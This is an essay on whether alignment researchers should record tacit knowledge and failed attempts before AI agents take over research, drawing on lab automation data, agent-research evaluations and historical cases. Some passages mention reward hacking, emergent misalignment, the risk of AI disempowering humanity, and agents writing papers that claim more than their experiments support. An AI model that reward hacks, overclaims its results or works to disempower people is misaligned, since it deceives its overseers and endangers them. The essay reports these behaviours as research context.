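# Writing up past work or advancing research: how alignment researchers might split the time before automation

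## What is the choice, and how does automation change it?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. The field is small. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, around 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and by 2025 the number had grown about sixfold. Researchers who expect AI systems to take over much of this work have to decide how to use the time until then.

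Suppose an alignment researcher has a year to work with. She has a folder of abandoned projects containing unfinished notebooks, chat threads in which her team argued about whether to continue, and an unpublished draft. She also has an idea for a new experiment that looks promising. She could spend the year writing up, which means turning what she already knows into a record that other people or AIs can use. Or she could pursue new results, meaning findings, methods, proofs or tools that did not exist before. She will probably do some of both, so she has to decide how to split her time, and that depends a good deal on who or what carries on the work after her.

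Alignment research is automated when AI systems do most of it with little human help. This will happen gradually. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) ranks alignment work by how easily AI can take it over. Running well-specified experiments comes first, then open-ended technical work in a known domain, then turning a vague worry into a precise question (such as defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it), and finally judging which directions are worth pursuing. This ordering is informed opinion, and Africa concedes that the quantitative evidence on making questions precise is thin.

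Handover is the point at which people let AI systems choose a line of research, carry it out and judge the outcome largely on their own. It goes further than automation, since a laboratory could automate nearly all of its experiments without handing over anything, as long as people still decide which experiments matter and whether to believe the results.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, since dissolved, said in 2023 that it aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, has pointed out that systems able to help that much would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so a good deal of alignment work has to be done before they help. When the publication Transformer asked alignment researchers which test would show that a system is ready to do alignment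 research, they knew of none. Competitive pressure could therefore lead labs to hand over the research before anyone has agreed on what would justify it, which makes it risky to leave writing up past work until the final month.

### What there is to write up, and who would read it

Some of what she could record is tacit knowledge, meaning things she knows how to do or judge but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contains an example. The researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One agent failed to produce two well-known kinds of bad behaviour in a language model: reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in its training objective, and emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers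 makes a model misbehave broadly. Africa, who reviewed that attempt, attributed much of the failure to small, hand-made datasets and added that both effects are "finicky to elicit by default". People who have elicited them many times presumably have a feel for what works, and a methods section conveys only part of it.

Then there are failed attempts, lines of work that did not give the results people hoped for, whether or not the underlying idea is wrong. Africa mentions Google DeepMind's work on debate, a proposed way to supervise strong systems by having them argue opposite sides before a judge. Even a strong team ran into snags that were hard to foresee, such as juries whose members gave verdicts that were too correlated. These snags don't refute debate, but they are useful to know about for anyone setting up a debate experiment.

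Agenda reasoning is a person's or team's reasons for choosing, changing or dropping a research direction. In a side comment to his review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's study. The team wanted a space of personality traits to search and optimise over when training the personas of future models. The agent had measured the geometry of such a space without that use in view.

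Different readers need different things from a written record. A colleague can manage with a page and a conversation. A newcomer needs the background that colleagues share, including the parts nobody thinks to mention. An AI agent that consults the record while working can read the whole folder, including unedited notes and logs, but somebody has to give it access, and it may not recognise which of four hundred notes matters. Africa reports, at second hand, that Anthropic has named insufficient context as one of its remaining obstacles to automation and has turned to shared documents partly for that reason. A model could also be trained on the record, but the text has to reach the developer before training, and the writer has little say over what the model retains. How much research judgement a model would learn this way is conjecture.

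### Why automation disturbs an old trade-off

Researchers have always had to choose between running the next experiment and writing up the last one. They usually run the next experiment, because careers depend on results and few people read a careful account of something that didn't work.

Cheap research labour changes the case for both advancing research and writing up past work. If agents can run her promising experiment in two years' time for the price of the computation, the main benefit of running it now is an earlier answer, which can matter a great deal if later decisions depend on it. But agents can also draft a write-up from the folder. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in OpenAI's internal figures for August to October 2026, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, against 43% for building research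 infrastructure. The part of writing up that still needs her is then whatever the files do not contain and only she can supply.

Speeding up one part of a process also moves the bottleneck elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once its model Claude was writing most of the code. Africa concludes that in research, choosing a good direction becomes more valuable as execution takes less effort. That favours recording judgement over recording technique, if judgement can be recorded at all.

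The likely audience has changed too. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, many times the number of people in the alignment field. Thousands of agents may now read a note that three colleagues would have skimmed, provided it is stored where they can find it.

Some of the knowledge exists only in the heads of a few hundred people who may soon stop doing the work themselves. A researcher who supervises agents for two years will likely forget why a particular run went wrong. Researchers can often run an experiment later, but if they put off writing down what they know, they may forget it. Nobody has measured how fast this knowledge fades in alignment research, so the point rests on argument rather than data.

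### How far automation has got by late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) claims that the company now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take an experienced person a few days. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people give to agents and is a poor guide to how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

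OpenAI's sequel of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates without human help. Between March and October, the estimate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. An intern that handles jobs of several days still fails at most afternoon-long jobs when left alone, so the September definition depends heavily on the words "under human direction". Success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for serving models.

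OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The article also reports that the researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. The staff who worked on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. One researcher had no confidence that the human lead in ideas would last.

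Anthropic presented its own scale for AI involvement in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop), as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic based these measurements on Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two weaknesses that the company admits, the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems rate AI work.

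Both companies' figures cover AI development as a whole and don't isolate alignment research. At Anthropic, in one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI systems drove. This weakly suggests that the company delegates safety work to AI systems at least as readily as its other AI research and development, but the data cover only one week and compute is a poor proxy for research effort.

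Outside evaluators are less optimistic about AI doing research unaided. METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The summary also says that the speedup came mostly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. In October Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In these early results on a single technique, the best attempts reached 15% of the human method's gain, after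 thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

### Two research questions given to agents

Kirgis and colleagues provide the closest look at how agents fail. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look the answer up, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Most tests of AI research instead have agents improve a score that a program can check, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did.

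The questions came from two submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, including Africa, asked whether one can break a language model's persona into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, which bears directly on alignment. A group at the University of Toronto asked an ordinary machine-learning question, which was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a foundation model for tabular data loses accuracy after deployment, but not when the data shift harmlessly.

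The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw agent framework. Each had six days, $3,000 of API credit, GPU time, a virtual machine and access to the open web, and could send drafts to AI reviewers. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising paths. During the runs, the organisers fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite.

On a scale of 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 (reject) and the tabular paper a 1 (strong reject). But the literature reviews impressed the authors, the agents had run hundreds of GPU hours of experiments without trouble, and the starting hypotheses resembled the authors' own first ideas. The persona agent also made a mildly surprising finding, that fine-tuning a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave broadly. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the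 agents to get stuck in a loop of unresolvable errors, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except the one bug.

The agents' weak point was judgement. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tabular agent tried six approaches on small or synthetic datasets and discarded them all within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but instead of trying a fundamentally new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offered no advantage. The paper claimed far more than the agent's experiments could support. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, although he also said that in his own experience those signals don't work.

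Neither agent abandoned its project and started over, though both could have spawned a subagent with no memory of the failed approach. They switched to a narrower hypothesis when one failed and added caveats when an AI reviewer criticized the design. Kirgis and colleagues also report that the agents had poor awareness of their resources, ending both runs with over half the API budget unspent, and drifted from their instructions, including the page limit. A rerun of the tabular question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of this pattern, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

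Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions in mind. The agents had to produce a paper and could not abstain, which may have pushed the tabular agent towards its negative result. Some of the core team have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a bias. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents' problem was creativity, judgement or a kind of lock-in. OpenAI's Astra models came out later. Even so, the scores were far from borderline, and the weakness in judgement matches what OpenAI's researchers report about their own agents.

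The experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have done better with the researcher's folder, because they were deliberately given no record of the authors' dead ends or of the purpose behind the persona study. It does give one reason for caution about relying on such a record. The AI reviewers had raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents had read them. But the serious objections were listed with minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Agents could make the same mistake with a record of what went wrong, unless its author also says which failures should make a reader change course.

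## How much tacit knowledge can be put on record, and at what cost?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi based his account of tacit knowledge on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Cycling was one of his examples. A cyclist can write down the steps, but someone who has memorised them will still fall off. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013) explains that Polanyi thought such skills pass from master to apprentice, often without the apprentice noticing. Polanyi also counted scientists' hunches and informed guesses as tacit knowledge.

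This need not make writing up nearly useless for the knowledge that matters most, because "tacit" covers three kinds of knowledge, which the sociologist Harry Collins has distinguished. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because people keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or don't realise that the listener lacks it. In principle, a record can hold all of it. Somatic tacit knowledge, or bodily skill, is harder to pass on. An engineer can describe the physics of balancing a bicycle, but the description doesn't help a beginner to balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Cycling in city traffic, for example, depends on local habits about who gives way and what a driver's glance means, which newcomers learn by taking part.

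Taber's review of Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* reports Collins's view that individuals are parasites on knowledge that society holds, and that machines cannot act on social context as people do. Collins wrote this before developers had trained language models on a large share of everything people have written. Whether such training gives a model some part in what a community knows is an open question, and the answer matters a great deal for how much tacit knowledge can be put on record.

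An alignment researcher's sense of which problems are promising is probably a mixture of different kinds of tacit knowledge. Suppose she reads a proposal and immediately says it won't work. She may be remembering two teams that tried something similar, which she could explain in a paragraph. She may have read so many model transcripts that an answer looks wrong to her before she can say why. This resembles bodily skill, and written rules would convey little of it. A large set of examples with her verdicts attached might do better, since models learn from examples. Or she may be applying her colleagues' shared sense of what counts as a convincing result and which dangers deserve attention. That collective sense is unsettled in alignment, where researchers still disagree about whether the field has agreed methods and exemplary problems, so a description of it could be out of date within a year.

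Nobody has measured the proportions of this mixture. Other fields offer some evidence on how much of what experts call intuition is knowledge they could state but haven't, and on what it takes to get them to state it.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory first ran the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. It kept the device classified until announcing it in 1970. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and of five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

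Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another laboratory through visits, phone calls or the movement of staff. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, someone spent a longer period at the other laboratory. Everyone who passed on the know-how had built a working laser. Twice, scientists told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

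Some of this was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which is a good way to keep secrets because a visitor doesn't know what to ask.

The failures that didn't involve secrecy are more instructive. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes builders who worked from a circuit diagram and naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change in current) was too high and the laser didn't work. People who had visited a working laboratory copied its awkward metal frame, which held the capacitor up close to the electrode. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of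 the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Meanwhile, a second British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that talking to each other could have saved about six months and £2,000, as much as the equipment for a whole laser might cost.

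Each of these lessons fits in a sentence: the wire should be short, and the exact curve doesn't matter. But they went unsaid because the people who had working lasers didn't know which features mattered. One of them told Collins that he had four theories of how the device worked, all contradicting each other. Even an honest and thorough account from him could easily have left out the length of the wire, whereas a photograph of his bench would have shown it. This is a reason for an alignment researcher with a folder of old projects to keep the raw material as well as the tidy summary.

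Passing on knowledge in person took a lot of time from the people who had it. One of the laser's inventors reported that requests for talks and conference appearances had halted his development work for a year, in which he travelled 86,000 miles. The most advanced British laboratory became less welcoming as enquiries piled up. Better documents helped somewhat, but didn't replace conversation. When a journal printed unusually complete instructions, with scale drawings and part numbers, an American university group that wanted to follow them began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right. After the call, the group decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

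Collins chose this case as an illustration and concedes that it suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in hardware. His later fieldwork among experimental scientists also supports the argument. In a study of a different measurement, Collins (2001) attributed at least part of a long delay to a failure to pass on the skill needed to make the measurement.

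Alignment researchers have one large advantage over the laser builders. Much of their work is software, so sharing the code, data and settings gives someone else a working copy, including details as easy to overlook as the laser's short wire. But a laboratory that had missed something found out immediately, because its laser didn't work. An AI agent that has misunderstood the point of a research direction may get no signal at all, and can still write a fluent paper. It can ask the researcher, as the laser builders asked each other, but only while she is still around and has time to answer.

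### Weapons designers after the last test

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Later designers would have the documents, but they would partly have to reinvent the weapons to build them again.

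According to interviews with nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos, which Buffett summarises, a newcomer with a background in physics needed about five years to become useful and ten to count as fully experienced. Computer codes predicted how a weapon would behave, but designers needed judgement to know which parts of a prediction to trust, and several called the work an art.

In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi also recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. By June 1945 Soviet scientists had detailed descriptions and measurements of the American plutonium bomb from their spies, but they still took four years to explode a copy. British scientists, who had worked on parts of the original project, needed five years. The original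 had taken 23 months. This history is weaker evidence than the interviews, because the Soviet Union also had to build reactors and make the plutonium, and the dates don't show how much of the delay came from missing skill.

After 1992 the weapons laboratories tried to preserve what their designers knew. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), based on an anthropologist's six years at Los Alamos, describes these efforts in detail. Staff collected and scanned drawings, memos, reports and the input files for computer models. Sandia, which did much of the engineering, filmed groups of experts discussing old programmes and made the transcripts searchable. According to Sandia's *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge*, the aim was to capture what engineers had shared with colleagues but never written down. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that retired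 designers were returning for interviews about details that would not be found in any blueprint, and that the archive would be big enough to fill a major library.

The laboratories also trained people. Los Alamos set up a two-year classified course for new designers, who each wrote a thesis that senior designers examined. Sandia took about a dozen junior engineers at a time out of their normal jobs for a year to train them.

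Good interviews needed an interviewer who had done the work. Sandia Lab News (2016) describes a documentary about the testing programme that took a decade to make. Al Chabai, a retired field tester, conducted most of the interviews, and the film's maker explained that she "just didn't have the knowledge to ask the questions that he knew to ask". Recording also competed with current work. None of the three laboratories ever committed to a comprehensive programme, mainly because most staff cared more about the weapons they were responsible for that year than about what their successors might forget. Meanwhile, between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers and lost more than 400.

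The anthropologist doubted that the archives would achieve much. A memo written during preparations for a test had made sense to the people preparing it, but after testing ended, a reader would have to work out what the memo had been for. One retiree spent an afternoon annotating data from the 1980s because a person without test experience wouldn't know to allow for the many things that could have affected their quality. "This is all in my head," he said. Training looked more promising. The lecturers on the Los Alamos course mixed the physics with stories of designs that had failed embarrassingly and apparent dead ends that had proved useful, so the newcomers learned how designers had thought as well as what they had concluded.

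Nobody knows whether all this preserved the ability to design a weapon, because nobody has tested a new one. By 2006 no one had openly challenged the credibility of the American arsenal, but that shows confidence and is weak evidence of skill. Buffett looked at the Livermore laboratory in 2013 and judged that neither its working environment nor its data system did much to pass on tacit knowledge. The laboratories had also replaced some of the old skill instead of saving it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* explains that they trained a new generation to work differently, using supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers at the laboratories still say that the reliability of the weapons ultimately depends on expert judgement.

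For decades, test explosions in the Nevada desert corrected weapons designers whenever their judgement was wrong. Alignment researchers have had little such correction, especially about systems more capable than people, so a faithful record of their judgement would preserve mistakes along with insights and give readers no easy way to tell them apart. Alignment work is also about to speed up, whereas weapons design had stopped. Even at Los Alamos, advocates of preservation admitted that much of the technology they were documenting was becoming obsolete. Alignment techniques could become obsolete within months, which strengthens the case for recording judgement over technique.

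### Explaining a way of thinking

Knowledge can also disappear while the people who have it are alive and publishing. The mathematician William Thurston began his career on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he recalls proving dramatic theorems faster than he could write them up, though he published at least the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because they thought he was leaving little to solve. Graduate students stopped taking it up, and Thurston soon turned to other things himself, though he thought many approachable questions remained. In 1994 he believed that few mathematicians still understood anything close to what the experts had known when he worked on foliations.

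He put part of the blame on his papers. They presented his conclusions in a formal style, for readers who already shared his background. They also included occasional remarks that meant a lot to him but mystified almost everyone else, such as that a certain invariant measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. He also thought he had left too little for other people to take credit for.

When Thurston moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he reversed his priorities. He wrote up definitions, examples and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish some theorems he could prove. Every couple of months he sent notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers called the notes beautiful and said their seminar had just spent three weeks working out the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts of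 a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and the reverse was true for other parts. Some parts took everyone an hour because the necessary concepts existed only in his head.

By Thurston's account, many mathematicians acquired a working understanding of the subject, the field thrived, and others found their own proofs of his main theorem. The work also meant that he published less than he felt he should have, never properly delivered several other projects, and lost touch to some extent with the field he had been explaining. The explanation mattered more than the theorem itself. Thurston expected a proof of the full conjecture behind the theorem to take a different route and make his special case obsolete, as Grigori Perelman's proof did about a decade later.

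This is one man's account of his own career, comparing two different subjects, and mathematicians might have left foliations anyway. He was also defending his own work. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his geometry as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that he had identified weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but said he had avoided their main concern, which was honesty about what has been proved and a written record that contains the proof. An alignment researcher who writes up her way of thinking and leaves the supporting experiments for later would face the same complaint.

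Thurston's view of mathematics is close to Collins's idea of collective knowledge. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes a 2010 post in which he wrote that mathematics only exists "in a living community of mathematicians". He had also noticed that newcomers read a subject's papers more literally than the people who wrote them, so the formal machinery gradually displaces the thinking behind it. An AI system that has only the papers is in the same position. But some of Thurston's obstacles mostly don't apply to AI readers. They don't need credit for theorems, nobody can advise them to choose another field, and a model that has read both topology and analysis may not need the hour's lecture. They would still lack whatever Thurston knew but never wrote down.

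Group theorists ran into the same trouble on a larger scale. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof filled roughly 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors. The project's leaders announced in the early 1980s that it was complete. Few people understood how the parts fitted together, and young mathematicians had little reason to learn because the question seemed closed. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon decided to write a single, more orderly proof while people who knew the original were still working. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. The tenth appeared in 2023, and more are planned.

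The original proof also had a gap, because one large case rested on a long manuscript that its author had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with more than a thousand pages of new argument. Specialists had known about it, but an outsider reading the journals in 1990 would have had great difficulty noticing it. Alignment may well have similar gaps, where everyone in the field repeats a claim that goes back to an experiment nobody wrote up. Experts could identify these claims in an afternoon.

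The full rewrite is a poor model for alignment, though. It has taken up much of several careers over four decades, and it made sense because the result was settled and a careful reader can check every step of a proof. Most alignment arguments aren't settled and can't be checked that way. A streamlined proof also deliberately leaves out most of the false starts, which may be more useful than the proof to someone choosing what to try next.

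### Recording research as it happens

Most of these efforts began late, when the experts had retired, grown old or forgotten the details. Memory is unreliable even over short periods. Collins quotes a theoretical physicist who said that many people forget within six months who gave them an idea. It would be better to keep records of the work as it happens, including details that don't seem important, like the length of the laser's wire.

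A proposal from the time of GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would have alignment researchers deliberately record how they work, to provide training data for models that might later do alignment research. A ten-page paper can leave out years of thought, so a model trained only on papers has little evidence of how researchers reached their conclusions. The proposal starts with existing material, such as the edit history in Google Docs. A developer could show a model a half-written document and train it to predict the author's next edits, with the reviewers' comments included. Keeping Slack messages and emails would also take no extra work. Screen recordings and keystroke logs would capture the rest of the working day, and recorded meetings would capture people explaining their ideas and objecting to each other's. The most demanding suggestion is that researchers explain their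 reasoning aloud as they work.

The proposal errs on the side of keeping too much data, because storage is cheap and discarded data can't be recovered. That reasoning holds up well. The hope that alignment researchers would have better data than other fields, so that AI systems would speed up safety work more than capabilities work, looks weaker now. A recording of someone debugging a training run is about equally useful for both. By the proposal's own account, its data would also matter less if developers trained research models mainly by rewarding good results, and developers now rely heavily on such training. But that training works best where a program can check the answer. No such check exists for choosing a research direction, so examples of people doing it may keep their value.

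Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), gave the only estimate of how much time spoken commentary adds. He had filmed himself training a toy model to see whether it could work out the positions of words in a text without positional embeddings, the component that normally supplies them. He estimated that narrating his normal work would make it take 10 to 20% longer. If a researcher narrated everything, that would add four to eight hours to a forty-hour week. Narrating one hour a week would add six to twelve minutes. Choosing a good teaching problem and editing the video took Nanda longer, but an AI model learning from the recordings wouldn't need either.

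This estimate comes from one person, who was already making videos to teach others. It also counts only time, and talking while working may change the thinking. Thurston wrote that he had to quiet his mind to notice his intuitions, and that words and logic "rattling around" could inhibit them. If that is common, commentary would interfere most with the judgement that is hardest to record any other way. A researcher could avoid this by working in silence and explaining her choices a few minutes later, though she would forget some of her thinking.

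Recordings also take work to make usable. Sandia has a civilian counterpart to the weapons archive, a site for its staff who work on the nuclear fuel cycle. Sandia Lab News describes recorded sessions with experts and recent retirees, searchable transcripts, and links to every document the experts mentioned. The site gets about 2,000 visits a month from 180 employees, or around eleven each, so people evidently look things up there, though the count doesn't show whether they find what they need. AI systems can now do the transcribing and linking cheaply.

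The objections to recording are mostly about who else might see the records. If everything that alignment researchers have written, said and typed were kept in a single collection, one hacker or leaker could expose all of it. Some of it would be dangerous if misused, such as interpretability work that also shows how to make a model more capable. A public model trained on the collection might reveal a company's confidential research or someone's personal details, or imitate a particular researcher well enough for a user to practise persuading them. The weapons laboratories faced a more extreme version of this problem. In 1999 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that their planned network of weapons knowledge would be the most attractive target for nuclear espionage ever created, and the laboratories never built it. The risk is much smaller if the records stay within one team and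 only a closed internal model reads them.

Someone who agrees to a meeting hasn't agreed to let a recording of it become training data. Colleagues who know they are being recorded may also stop saying that an idea is bad, and those criticisms are the most valuable part of the record. The proposal recommends asking every participant and telling them exactly what the recording is for. It would let researchers store their own data and decide when to release them, and it warns against a culture in which people feel obliged to take part. But a voluntary archive will have gaps where people were embarrassed or disagreed.

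When the proposal appeared, its author knew of no researchers in any field who were recording their own work to train a future model. Since then, no alignment team is publicly known to have carried out the full version, which would record screens, meetings and commentary. Existing compilations of published alignment writing contain only finished posts and papers. The closest thing to the proposal is a byproduct of working through coding agents, which leaves a log of every instruction and correction a researcher types. Software can compile records from those sessions. The logs show what a researcher told the agent to do, but they include her reasons and the ideas she dropped before opening a session only if she typed them.

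## Do AI research agents do better with records of failed attempts?

A record of failed attempts is worth the time it takes to write only if its readers then do better work. Two 2026 papers tested this directly, with AI agents as the readers. In both, agents with records did somewhat better on average, but on two tasks a capable agent with the record did worse than one without it.

### A research folder written for agents

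Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Last Human-Written Paper* that ordinary research papers leave out dead ends to tell a tidy story, and describe methods in enough detail to convince a reviewer but not enough for an agent to run them. They propose that researchers instead publish a folder of linked files with four layers. One layer holds the reasoning, including each claim, the experiment behind it and the result that would refute it. Another holds the code and explains its settings. A third holds the raw results, which are kept separate so that an agent checking a claim can rerun the experiment without seeing the expected numbers. The last is a branching history of the project's questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction, which records the hypothesis behind each dead end, how it failed and the lesson.

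Researchers wouldn't have to fill in this folder by hand. Liu and colleagues wrote the Live Research Manager, a set of plain-language instructions for an ordinary coding agent to keep the records. At the end of each working session, the agent reviews the conversation, the code changes and the outputs. It picks out events such as a decision or an abandoned approach and files each one in the right layer. It labels each event as the researcher's idea, the agent's suggestion, the agent's action or a suggestion that the researcher revised. An agent's suggestion keeps that label until the researcher confirms it.

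The software keeps observations that don't fit anywhere yet in a holding area until there is a sign that the researcher considers the matter closed, such as her saying so or an experiment settling it. It also treats a topic as closed if she hasn't returned to it for five turns and has left no question open, so it could file away an idea she had only postponed.

This only works for researchers who do all their work through a coding agent. The experiments also don't show how well the software captures a live project, because the team compiled the records for them after the fact from papers, code, grading criteria and transcripts of earlier agent runs.

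To measure what papers leave out, the team used PaperBench, a benchmark for which experts listed everything an agent must get right to reproduce 23 machine-learning papers. Of these 8,921 requirements, the papers fully specified 45.4%, partly specified 50.2% and omitted 4.4%. The most common gap was a missing hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. An AI model made these judgements from the papers alone, so the accompanying code may supply some of the missing details. These percentages cover missing instructions and don't count failed attempts that the papers left out.

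To study failures, the team used transcripts of 24,008 agent runs that METR had collected. Runs that fell short of a reference score used 59.2% of the tokens and 90.2% of the money. Someone has to explore each dead end once, but effort is wasted when later agents explore it again. The clearest case of repetition was runs that re-derived solutions other agents had already found, which used 14.4% of the tokens.

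The first experiment tested whether agents could find information in the folder. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 450 questions about 30 papers and tasks, scoring 93.7% with the folder and 72.4% with conventional material. On the 35 questions about failures, the scores were 81.4% and 15.7%. The experiment's setup practically guaranteed that gap, because the conventional material for those questions was a polished paper that a language model had written about the official solution, and it left out failed attempts by design. The result does show that an agent can usually find a failure in a large folder.

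In the second experiment, agents tried to reproduce results from 15 of the papers. Agents with the folder met 64.4% of the requirements, weighted toward harder tasks, while agents with the paper and its code met 57.4%. The gap grew from 4.9 points on easy tasks to 8.5 on hard ones. On one reinforcement-learning paper, the agent with the folder rewrote the code in a different framework, cut its memory use from 30.8 to 1.8 gigabytes and trained 17 models. The other agent struggled with the original software and managed three training attempts.

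This comparison wasn't fair, though. The team had compiled the folders partly from the experts' list of requirements, which includes settings that the papers omit, and the judge then graded both agents against requirements from that list. Some of the gain may come from the folders containing information about the grading criteria. Liu and colleagues also count eight wins, five ties and two losses for the folder, but by their own scores the conventional agent did better on five of the 15 papers, and by five points or more on three of those. Published papers also record few failures, so these folders contained few too, and the experiment mostly tested whether complete settings help.

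### Five open-ended tasks

The third experiment tests records of failure. It used five tasks from RE-Bench, METR's collection of AI research problems in which a program scores each solution and there is always room to improve. Each agent started from the official solution and had eight hours and $50 to beat its score. One agent had the official code and a paper-style account of it. The other also had a record of the attempts from about twenty earlier agent runs on the same task. The team removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the official score, so the agent could not copy a winning answer.

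By the team's account, the agent with the record made a useful start sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. The clearest benefit came on a task in which someone had scrambled the table a language model uses to represent words. After 19 minutes, the agent without the record tried to work out the original order, but it recovered only 43 distinct positions out of 50,257 and gave up. Five and a half hours later, it had forgotten this and tried again. The agent whose record listed the approach as a dead end never tried it. Even so, the two agents' progress was almost identical for the first three hours, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent with the record started sooner on every task.

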